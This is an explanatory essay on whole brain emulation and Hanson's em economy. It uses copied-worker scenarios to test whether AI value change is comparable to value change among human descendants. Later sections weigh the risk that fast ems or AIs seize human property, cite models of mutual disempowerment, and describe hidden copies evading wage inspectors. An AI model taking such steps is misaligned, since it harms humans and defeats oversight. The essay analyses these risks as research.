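# Economies of emulated humans as a test of whether human and AI value change are alike

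## What brain emulation is and what it is used to test

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer would run a detailed model of a particular person's brain, and the model would behave as that person would. Writers on the subject call the resulting mind an em, short for emulation, though older texts say "upload". Nobody is close to making a human em. Economists and philosophers have still written a good deal about how ems would live, mainly because an em would be a file that anyone holding it could copy. If one em did a job well, a million copies could do it too, and copies might soon do most of the work there is. A society of that kind is an em economy.

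Em economies now also matter in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some writers say that AI with strange values would be no worse than what human descendants will become anyway. An em economy lets a reader test that claim by considering strange human descendants without AI.

### From brain to program

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early account of brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Scientists first learn how the brain's small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, change state in response to the signals they receive. They then take one brain apart and record each unit's state and connections. Finally, they run a model of all the units on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole model should respond to the world much as the original brain did, even if nobody understands how the units together produce a thought. Hanson compares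 this to porting software, because a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how it works.

Present-day researchers split the work in a similar way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three jobs: recording activity in a living brain, mapping the wiring of a dead one, and building the computer model. The mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The wiring map shows which cells connect but doesn't settle how they behave, so researchers also need the recordings.

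Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's output, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of that output, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it will probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A chatbot trained on someone's letters is therefore an AI with that person's manner rather than an em, and it may not share that person's values.

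Philosophers disagree about whether an em would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) leans towards thinking it would be conscious but is unsure whether it would be the same person.

### What sets an em apart from a person

An em begins with a human's memories, skills and values. It differs from that human in what its owner, or the em itself, can do with the file that stores it.

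The most important difference is that an em can be copied. A technician could read out an em's state and write it into a second computer while the original kept running. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as they had different experiences. The copy would need no childhood or training. Hanson points out that the number of ems could therefore grow as fast as factories made hardware, provided someone paid for it.

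Ems could also run at different speeds. Hanson describes an example of an em that lives about 260 times faster than a biological human, so it experiences a year in about a day and a half. Values that would take many generations to shift among biological people could shift among such ems in a single year, leaving outsiders very little time to notice or object.

Hanson mentions backups of emulated minds as a route to near immortality, since a saved copy can replace a mind lost to an accident. But an employer with an archive of saved states could also keep restarting a worker from the morning when the worker was most willing.

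### How far the technology has come

Most progress so far has been with very small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its first wiring diagram in 1986. They now have about ten complete maps of its brain, from different individuals. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, and the best models reproduce only basic behaviour, such as its zigzag crawl.

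The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, Google and their collaborators published the complete wiring of its brain and nerve cord in September 2026, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Within days people online had attached the map to video games and robots. Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The simulated fly playing Beat Saber had been tuned to a single music track and hardly used its visual input. More generally, Mineault notes that the map gives the number of connections between two cells but not their exact strength, their delay or the cells' electrical properties, so modellers have to guess or fit these. One well-known model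 gave every neuron in the fly brain the same settings and still produced some simple behaviour.

A louder dispute had broken out that March, when the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly and its chief executive, by Carboncopies' account, seemingly confirmed that the company had uploaded the animal. The model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and drove a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. The company's own write-up, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes a work in progress. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to use the word "uploaded" without very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment, as Mindplex reported in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

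Lifelike movement is weak evidence that an emulation is accurate. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The hybrid walked like a real fly. No worm brain has ever controlled six legs, so the realism came from the training and was not evidence about either animal. A convincing emulation of a human (an "em") would pose the same problem, because its behavior could also come from training rather than from the copied brain.

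Mammals are much further off. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and a whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The second figure is probably already out of date, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI tracing has brought the cost of checking down to about that of imaging. They put the cost per mapped neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

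Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104. A whole brain has 86 billion neurons, and images of it would fill two to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, to be trained on five years of new data, but The Transmitter notes open questions about whether it is feasible or useful (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Such a model will be a simulation in the sense above unless it also reproduces the brain's internal causes.

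The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names experimental data as the main obstacle to further progress, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. For larger brains, the best evidence is expert opinion. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. An emulation would need roughly this to be true. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's memories, and 62% if scientists had recorded from that brain beforehand. The median predicted dates for a first emulation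 were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

These dates deserve little weight. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists whom the survey reached replied, and they did so before the latest fly map and two years of fast progress in AI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away", which could mean half the wait that the survey's dates imply. Hanson asked what would happen if ems arrived before human-level AI. That order now seems unlikely, because AI has since moved far ahead of emulation. The em economy is still usable as a thought experiment, since that does not depend on when ems arrive.

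### The parity claim

The parity claim is that value change through AI is no worse in kind than the value change expected among human descendants. Hanson argues for a version of it in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay for Quillette. He argues that AIs will be descendants too, because they will inherit human culture, and that it is a mistake to fight one's descendants for being strange.

Human and AI value change are hard to compare directly because a future AI differs from a present-day person in both origin and circumstances. Engineers train it rather than scanning it from a brain, and it has copies, runs fast, and competes for work with others like it. Someone who dislikes how a population of AIs has turned out cannot easily tell which difference is responsible. Ems share the AI's circumstances but come from human brains. Each starts with a person's attachments and conscience, so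 if value disappears from an em economy, an alien starting point cannot be the reason.

Suppose a firm buys the right to copy a bookkeeper. It keeps whichever copies work longest, copies those again, and repeats this for a thousand rounds. The result is ten million bookkeepers who care about balanced ledgers and almost nothing else. They have no friends, want none, and are content. A second firm runs an AI bookkeeper, trained from scratch, that has exactly the same wants.

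A reader may decide that the ten million are fine because they are people living as they like, however odd they are. Then strangeness alone cannot condemn the AI, whose wants are no stranger, though it might still be objectionable because it deceives its owners, seizes power, or has no experiences at all. Or the reader may decide that the ten million are a dreadful waste of what the bookkeeper once was. In that case, saying that "AIs are our descendants" will not reassure anyone by itself, because the bookkeepers are descendants in a much stricter sense and still turned out badly.

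Someone could consistently accept the em bookkeepers and reject the AI because the ems come from a human being. But they would then need to explain what the ten-millionth copy still has from the original human that the AI lacks, given that the copy and the AI want the same things.

### Drift, selection and loss

Two processes could produce those bookkeepers. One is value drift, in which a person, lineage or society comes to care about different things without anyone choosing the change on reflection. For example, an em might spend two hundred subjective years on ledgers and slowly stop missing her friends, without ever deciding to.

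Value selection is change in a population's values because holders of some values are copied more than others, even if no individual's values change. Suppose a share *p* of ems would happily work all night, and firms copy these ems *r* times as fast as the rest. After *t* rounds, their share is *pr*ᵗ / (*pr*ᵗ + 1 − *p*). If they start as 10% of the population and multiply twice as fast, they make up 78% after five rounds and 99% after ten. Hanson thought in 1994 that fast, cheap copying might in this way make Darwinian evolution a strong force on human values again.

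Drift and selection overlap, since a society that selection has transformed without anyone intending it has also drifted, but they call for different remedies. A backup can undo drift in a single mind. If the bookkeeper is restored from her first year, she misses her friends again. Selection leaves no earlier self to restore, so only some limit on who gets copied would help.

A change in values is easily confused with a loss of value. Values change when later minds care about different things, as when a lineage gives up music for chess, while value is lost when the world holds less that is worth having, for instance because nobody enjoys anything any more or nobody is left who could. Much of the disagreement about the parity claim is about how to tell the two apart. Judged by present human values, nearly every change is at least a partial loss. If each generation sets its own standard instead,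 we will hardly ever find a loss, and even the ten million bookkeepers count as a success, since they approve of themselves. Most people probably want a standard somewhere in between, which is difficult to state in the abstract.

The em economies that people have described range from small departures from present life to very large ones. Hanson's 1994 essay describes one of the smallest, in which an ordinary contract lawyer agrees to let someone pay for a copy of her. Larger departures include copies that exist for an afternoon's task and then end, groups of copies whose members would die for one another, and workers whose minds someone has edited to make them work harder. In the most extreme case, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that competition has taken minds apart for efficiency, in an economy that may have nobody left in it to benefit. A person who accepts the lawyer's case and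 rejects Bostrom's has to say where between them the value is lost, and whether an AI would fall before or after that point.

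## How cheap copying selects for values: Hanson's uploaded lawyer

In Hanson's 1994 case, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Hanson supposes that the lawyer doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and that she will keep everything she can't share, such as her job, her spouse and her paintings. The copy will start with her skills and nothing else. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy can practise contract law, that depends mostly on whether a lawyer's wage, plus interest on any savings that come with the copy, would pay for such a life.

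One woman's copies may eventually make up her whole profession, even though nobody in this story has cruel or bizarre values and a decent person could make every choice in it.

### From one copy to a profession

The lawyer does not need to be rich to make copies of herself, because a copy can start out in debt. If lawyers earn well above what the copy needs, a lender can pay for the new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from her wages and still be glad to exist.

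Each copy also competes with every other lawyer. The original may dislike the competition or enjoy the company. Hanson combines both feelings into one figure, the lowest expected income at which she would agree to another copy. As long as the going wage is above that figure, she keeps agreeing to more copies, which pushes the wage down. Many uploads might reject this way of thinking, but that makes little difference if a few others accept it, because those few can supply as many lawyers as clients want to hire.

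Suppose 6,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year. Clients spend $600 million a year on contract work whatever its price, so they hire twice as many lawyers when the wage halves. An em lawyer pays $5,000 a year for hardware, in rent or loan repayments. Five of the lawyers become ems. Anna would agree to a copy only if it had $95,000 a year left after paying for hardware. Boris would require $55,000 per copy, Carmen $25,000 and David $7,000. Edith, who loves contract law and has simple tastes, would accept $1,000.

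| Yearly wage | Lawyers that clients hire | Who still agrees to copies |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6,000 | all five |
| $60,000 | 10,000 | Boris, Carmen, David, Edith |
| $30,000 | 20,000 | Carmen, David, Edith |
| $12,000 | 50,000 | David, Edith |
| $6,000 | 100,000 | Edith |

At a wage of $100,000, a lender would pay for a copy of any of the five. The new copies drive the wage down, and Anna stops agreeing to be copied almost at once. Below $60,000 Boris stops too, and his existing copies must learn another trade, retire or shut down. The human lawyers can't live on what the work now pays. When the wage reaches $6,000, Edith's copies hold all 100,000 contract-law jobs, about seventeen times as many as there were before.

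Hanson mentions some things that could slow this process. Lawyers differ in ability, early uploads would suffer from lacking an ordinary body, and a large family of copies might be short of fresh ideas in creative trades. But he thinks sameness could help in contract law, because many identical workers can build a reputation together. A lack of trained uploads would not protect a trade, since lenders would fund copies to learn it if it paid well enough.

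In the last step of the table, Edith's copies drive their own wage down to $6,000, which happens only if they bid against each other or against someone else who would work for as little. If they act together, they can hold the wage just under $12,000, the point at which David would come back. About 50,000 copies would then have nearly $7,000 each after hardware, or nearly $350 million in all, while 100,000 copies at $6,000 would have only $100 million. Hanson expects some families of copies to centralise their decisions about copying for this reason. In predicting the lowest wage, he assumes there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire.

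Hanson later gave a formula for the wage in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage equals the cost of hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Training adds little to the wage in a large clan, since $20 million spent on teaching Edith comes to $200 for each of 100,000 copies. But because two ems must compete, the wage depends on the second most willing person as well as the most willing.

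### Why values would change quickly

None of the five lawyers has changed their mind. Anna still wants her $95,000. The profession's values changed entirely through selection for one trait, the willingness to live on little. But copying Edith for that trait also copied everything else about her, so 100,000 lawyers now hold her views on religion, friendship and the treatment of animals, though no client or lender ever asked about them.

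Hanson took the underlying idea from Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), which models natural selection acting on what people want. In the long run, everyone in the model has the preferences that spread best in that environment, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. Present-day humans are plainly nowhere near this, as Europeans have grown rich and had fewer children. Hanson regards that as a temporary result of fast change, since living standards have been rising for only about a dozen generations. In a footnote he mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. Given enough time, a small group like that could outnumber everybody else, but human generations are slow and the world keeps changing.

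Copying removes the delay, since an em can start earning the money for the next copy immediately. It also makes inheritance far more exact, because a copy begins with all the values of the original, whereas human children pick up ideas their parents detest.

Lenders speed up this selection further because they choose deliberately. Hanson expects them to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are most likely to repay. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes investors picking the few humans who would stay flexible, cooperative and productive through short, poor and childless lives, then copying whichever of them did best. An unscrupulous lender might even try drugs or torture on a mind, restarting it from the same saved state until something worked. Hanson doesn't recommend this, and suspects nobody would need it because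 people already vary so much.

Selection would eventually slow down. At first it works on differences that already exist, such as the gap between Anna and Edith. Once Edith's copies are everywhere, it depends on age or hardship making them different from one another. Hanson thinks they might diverge quite readily, which would let lenders choose among them. He expects a member of a million-copy family to try hard to be different somehow, and he claims that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grew up apart.

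### What selection would favour

In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson wrote that if people like us ran a rich future civilisation, we could expect to approve of most of what they did. He then asked whether our descendants would want what we want. His 1994 essay had already given some answers for uploads.

Because copies cost money, Hanson expected long-run selection to favour values that bring a lineage the highest financial return on everything it invests in, including new copies, new skills and leisure. He therefore did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. People who are too shy about copying end up with a small share of the world's wealth, while those who copy themselves wildly because they like the idea of being numerous spread for a while and then run short of funds. Selection eliminates spending on "frills", Hanson's term for consumption that doesn't pay for itself in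 long-run productivity.

He also notes that the wages that matter are wages per unit of product, which explains why some leisure survives. Suppose Edith's hardware costs $5,000 a year. If she spends nothing on rest or company, she drafts 100 contracts a year, at $50 each. If she spends $1,000 on them, she drafts 150, at $40 each. If she spends $4,000, she drafts 160, at about $56 each. Clients hire the Edith who spends $1,000. She has friends and evenings off, and she may love her friends for their own sake, but she gets only as much of either as lowers the cost of her contracts.

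Attitudes to death would change as well. Hanson imagines a venture that might pay off hugely but will probably fail. If it fails, the copy who tries it will run out of money and lose her hardware. Many people would refuse because they see this as dying. Others would compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because they would lose only their memories since the last copy was made. Hanson expects this second attitude to spread, because people who hold it can take profitable risks that others refuse.

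That doesn't make recklessness profitable in general. Suppose a clan stakes all its wealth every year on a gamble that is equally likely to multiply it by 2.5 or by 0.3. The average result is a 40% gain. But a good year and a bad year together leave the clan with 0.75 of what it started with, and if it keeps gambling, its wealth will almost certainly shrink towards nothing. If the clan instead divides its money among a thousand copies with unrelated ventures, it will gain close to 40% every year. Hanson says in a footnote that selection should favour roughly logarithmic values for returns over short periods, which means caring about the ratio by which wealth grows or shrinks. A successful clan would therefore worry little about any single copy but guard carefully against anything that could ruin all of them together.

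Hanson thinks the wish for children might be the hardest value to change. Early technology probably couldn't grow an infant mind. Even once it could, raising a child would take decades, while copying an experienced adult would take moments. Other adults could also provide the new perspectives that children offer, and much more cheaply, so lineages that insisted on raising children would fall behind.

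Is any of this bad for Edith? Hanson says that uploads who copy themselves heavily show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. This is a fair point when the original has imagined the copy's life and would be happy to live it. But the copy has to live with a decision the original made. Someone who gives little thought to her copies will agree to be copied as readily as someone who is sure that they will be content, and a lender has no reason to prefer the second person if both sets of copies repay.

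### Where wages stop falling

Hanson describes two limits at which uploads could stop growing in number and their wages could stop falling. At the values limit, almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. At the subsistence limit, uploads can't get by on less, because any further cut in their living standard would reduce their productivity, and so their pay, by so much that they couldn't afford even the lower standard.

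David's $12,000 was a values limit. His copies could have lived on less, but he was unwilling to create copies who would have to. Edith's $6,000 is close to a subsistence limit, because if she gave up the last $1,000 she spends on rest and company, she would draft so many fewer contracts that each would cost more.

If everyone kept today's values, wages would stop falling at a values limit, the lowest pay that capable people would accept. Hanson grants that few people who would make productive uploads would now work for subsistence pay, so ems in such a world would live quite well. But the limit holds only while nobody capable will accept less, and employers will copy anyone who does. Selection therefore lowers the limit until it reaches subsistence. A society that wanted to keep wages above subsistence would need rules to do so.

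### Hughes's rules

The bioethicist James Hughes wanted such rules. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he called Hanson's future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected on a mailing list in March 2006, and a journal later published their exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Much of it concerns what Hanson had meant. He said he was forecasting, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is easiest to analyse. Hughes thought leaving out unions, minimum wages and welfare states was a political choice.

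Hughes proposed a legal maximum of 50 working hours a week and a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal. Uploads would have to spend at least 30% of their computing time on unpaid activities of their own. He also wanted limits on how many copies uploads could make, and he supported a basic income. He feared that without such policies, people could drift towards "hive-mind drone existences".

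Hanson replied that only preventing most uploads from ever existing could raise upload wages far above the cost of creating uploads. To avoid selection, a government would also have to limit the number of copies of each person. In the lawyer example, if the legal wage is $60,000, clients hire 10,000 lawyers, and 90,000 copies of Edith never exist. But Boris, Carmen, David and Edith would all agree to be copied at that wage, so employers could fill every post with copies of whichever of them worked hardest. Selection would continue, but for diligence instead of cheapness. A limit of 100 copies per person would keep the profession varied.

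Hanson's reply is less convincing against the 30% rule. Under that rule each copy of Edith still costs $6,000 but does only 70% of a year's work, so the price of a full year of legal work rises to about $8,600. Clients with $600 million to spend buy 30% less work. They still employ 100,000 Ediths, and each has nearly a third of her time to herself. This result depends on my assumption that clients spend a fixed sum. If they could easily switch to something cheaper, there would be fewer Ediths. Still, a rule about free time can keep far fewer Ediths from existing than a high minimum wage would. Hughes could have made this point, but he agreed that regulation would reduce the incentive to make uploads. He compared it to laws that sent children to school, which made children a luxury for parents who had once put them to work.

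Hughes also suggested that a government could let selection continue but change what it favors. The science-fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the debate, similarly proposed making the uploads' world complex and a little dangerous, so that investing carefully in a few offspring would work better than mass copying. He warned that uploads who had adapted to mass copying would probably think it immoral for anyone to stop them.

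### Would the rules hold?

Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, so a wage of $1 a year might rise to $10 at most, because employers could evade the law. If hardware cost $1 a year and the legal wage were $100, an upload called John Smith who wanted to start a business with 10,000 workers would have to pay legal staff $1 million a year. Running 10,000 hidden copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the expense of hiding them, and the copies would presumably not report him. To catch him, inspectors would need access to every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or a reliable way to estimate how many workers each product requires. They would also need to reach every country, because the whole industry would move to any place without a wage law. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance. He hoped that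 cheap automatic monitoring would make enforcement affordable, as speed cameras have for traffic laws, and that voters could decide how much monitoring to accept.

Hanson's tenfold ceiling is a guess, with no calculation behind it. It would also be much better for uploads than he makes it sound. Ten dollars a year is very little to a human, but an upload who needs only $1 a year to live could cover her expenses with about five weeks of work and have the rest of the year free. If regulators could raise wages that far, the typical upload would live well above subsistence. There would be fewer uploads, perhaps a tenth as many if employers' total spending stayed the same.

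### Do the missing copies count?

Hughes thought nobody could complain about uploads that were never created, because only people who exist have rights. Hanson disagreed. He was grateful that others had created him, and he thought creating a life worth living was a good deed. In his view, preventing vast numbers of uploads therefore counted against a high-wage policy, though it needn't settle the matter.

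Hughes pointed out that this leads towards the "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one. Hanson answered that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him. Someone who agrees with Hanson may well prefer 100,000 Ediths to 10,000 well-paid lawyers, while someone who agrees with Hughes can choose the lawyers without counting anybody as a loser, though the clients might be worse off.

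The same dispute affected what "redistribution" would mean. Hughes wanted money to go from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him who the poor were. Hanson said the poorest in dollars are the uploads that a policy prevents from existing. Among existing uploads, the heavily copied ones have the least money each, yet their clans are the most successful by number of copies. Hughes admitted that he didn't know whether to treat a clan as one very rich person or many poor ones. He suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

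Shulman and Bostrom (2020) offer a better defence of Hughes's limits in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They note that strictly refusing to count possible people has ugly results, since it gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. But they also imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to put down a deposit for the child's needs. People who could copy themselves might likewise have to share their vote with their copies. One can accept all of this and still believe, with Hanson, that the lives these limits prevent would have been good.

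During the debate Hughes also called Hanson's scenario a version of runaway AI, with "individual viral egos instead of one monolithic AI", and wanted policies to prevent both. This is close to the parity claim, but Hughes draws the opposite lesson from it. He would have us stop uncontrolled uploads, while Hanson would have us tolerate strange AIs. Edith's case supports Hughes to the extent that a single set of values took over a profession with no alien mind involved. It doesn't show that the two dangers are equally bad, because a hundred thousand copies of Edith, who is conscientious and likes contracts, could be far better to live alongside than one AI that cares about nothing human.

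### The people nobody copies

Anna and the 6,000 human lawyers still need an income. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how machines affect wages. At first, machines do a few jobs and make human work in the remaining jobs more valuable, so wages rise. Later, machines take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. An em that does a human's job for $6,000 brings on that later stage suddenly.

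Hanson answers that humans start out owning everything else. If people hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if a large part of upload wages goes to repaying those loans, then most humans will gain more from their assets than they lose in wages. In IEEE Spectrum he expects owners' wealth to grow about as fast as the economy, which he thinks could double every month or even every week. At one doubling a month, $1,000 in a broad fund would become about $4 million in a year. People with no savings would still have none, and Hanson told io9 that they might or might not receive charity.

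Hanson attaches several conditions to the happy outcome. Courts must enforce the loans, possibly by letting lenders refuse an entire clan when one copy has deliberately defaulted. People must also be able to spread their risks, for instance by trading a share of their future wages for a share in a fund. Tax laws that encourage families to put everything into a house would make this harder. If people failed to diversify and then demanded help, he would rather have politicians tax uploads than ban them, though the tax would take money from people who are poorer per head and give it to people who are relatively rich.

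The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and friend of Hanson's, accepts most of this economic argument. On Econlib (2011) he summarized their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer, while Thomas Malthus argued that they push wages down to subsistence. Caplan thinks monthly doubling is absurd, but humans could live well with far slower growth. Bostrom is gloomier. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to his book, he describes most humans as very poor "idle rentiers" who scrape by on savings or state support.

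All of these forecasts assume that the ems let humans keep their property. Hanson asks why short people don't rise up tonight and kill tall people. One reason is that they would have to wonder who was next, perhaps blond people, and another is that some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or masters and slaves. So Hanson wants uploads to live, work, lend and trade among humans under the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. In a footnote, he extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. Salib and Goldstein (2026) have since made a related case for giving AIs the legal right to hold property and make contracts. In their game-theoretic models, humans and AIs under present law each do best by permanently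 disempowering the other, and these rights would reduce that danger.

### Caplan's compounding risk

In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book on ems, Caplan bases his objection on the speed of ems, which would live through thousands of years in one of ours. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own, the chance over a single human year would be around 40%.

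More generally, if each em generation brings a risk *q* to humans, and *n* generations pass in a calendar year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If ems run at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasts 30 subjective years, about 33 generations pass in a calendar year. With a 1% risk per generation, humans' chance of getting through the year safely is 0.99³³, or about 72%, so the yearly risk is about 28%. Over two years, the risk is nearly 50%. With a 0.1% risk per generation, the yearly risk is only about 3%.

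Speed also weakens Hanson's point about friendship. A ten-minute chat with a human would take an em at this speed about a week. Hanson expects fast and slow ems to drift apart culturally. Caplan argues in a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, that the risk would rise over time for this reason. Within a few em generations, ems would have their own identity and friends, and they would face a small class that owned most of the world and did no work.

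Law and money may hold humans and ems together better than friendship. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson compares humans to retirees. We don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Ems will have retirees too, who would be vulnerable in similar ways, so every em generation has a selfish reason to leave human property alone. It is much less certain that this reason would last for a thousand em years, since it is hard to think of any absentee owners who kept their property that long.

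The two economists ended up closer than the argument suggests. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling readers not to worry, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that he wasn't asking for guarantees, but wanted to know whether his argument was wrong and, if so, where. They debated publicly that October, and Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant at most 30%.

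A weakness of Caplan's calculation is that it treats the risk in each generation as independent. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that ems would never turn on humans, and a 10% chance that they are dangerous, in which case each generation carries a 10% risk. The risk in the first generation is still 1%, but the risk over the year is now just under 10%, because most of the uncertainty is about what ems are like, and extra generations don't add to that uncertainty.

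Caplan thinks ems would be safe. He expects their makers to pick humble, robot-like workaholics who would never threaten anyone, so he would welcome ems if they were possible. Hanson's selection argument only partly supports him. Lenders want borrowers who repay, and Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if docile minds proved the most productive, the meek would inherit the Earth. But in the long run, selection favours whatever gives a lineage the highest return. Respecting human property is profitable while courts punish theft and every clan's savings depend on those courts. If some clans found a safe way to seize human-owned hardware, they would have room for more copies than the clans that held back.

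Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to protect humans' share and would design their successors to want the same. With ems, lenders could try this by refusing to copy anyone who did not want to protect that share. They would have to keep refusing through all 33 generations of the first year, even when a less scrupulous clan offered a better return.

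## Working life and values in The Age of Em

The lawyer example explains why lenders would copy the people who will work for the least, but not how those copies would spend a day or what they would care about. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* covers both, including the hours ems keep, the age at which they do their best work, their religion and their swear words.

In the *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other AI that can replace human workers, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody can make more than a few small adjustments to an emulated brain. He then applies standard findings from engineering, economics and psychology, and tries not to be original. His typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, so the em era lasts only a year or two but feels like millennia to ems.

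Hanson doesn't claim much certainty for his analysis. He expects it to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if its main assumptions hold, and to at least 10% without taking them for granted. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes this estimate in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, accepts that it isn't overconfident but finds the level of detail odd given such modest confidence. If twenty independent predictions each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 1%.

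### A thousand clans

Hanson expects about 1,000 clans, each made up of copies of one scanned person, to earn most of the wages in the em economy. According to the chapter summaries on the website of *The Age of Em*, these clans are so familiar that everyone knows them by a single name, such as "John". He compares their ability to that of Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Low wages depend on competition, and he expects nearly all wages to settle within about four times the cost of hardware once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful mental adjustments.

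Hanson relies on research into who is productive today to predict the clans' personalities. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had used dozens of articles on the subject. He concludes from them that ems would tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to get up early.

Even a weak correlation would matter with selection this strong. Suppose early rising has a correlation of only 0.2 with productivity, both follow bell curves, and employers copy the 1,000 most productive of eight billion people. Those 1,000 would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, and so about 1.1 above it in early rising. The average clan would get up earlier than 86% of people do now, though about one clan in seven would still sleep later than the average person. But this calculation assumes that a pattern among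 ordinary workers also holds for the top one in eight million, and nobody has data on that. The direction of cause also matters. If people marry more easily because they are successful, employers will pick married people to scan but have no reason to keep the ems married.

Clans would shape their members' values as well as their careers. Hanson expects a clan to advise each member using records of a vast number of nearly identical lives, and to police its members because it would be legally liable for what they did. Employers would often copy a whole team at once, and its members would work, socialise and retire together. Most ems would remember agreeing to the job they were made for, so Hanson thinks they would be more grateful to exist than people are now. If an em became depressed or lovesick, the team might revert to a version of her saved before the trouble started.

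### Long hours, with breaks

Hanson estimates that ems would work perhaps 12 subjective hours a day. To show that humans can live like this, he points out in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week from about 1820 to 1850, which is roughly six 12-hour days. Ems would work in much better conditions, usually in a handsome virtual office and without hunger or illness. Virtual luxury costs little, so an em on a subsistence wage could live in what looks like a palace, but would have hardly any free time to enjoy it.

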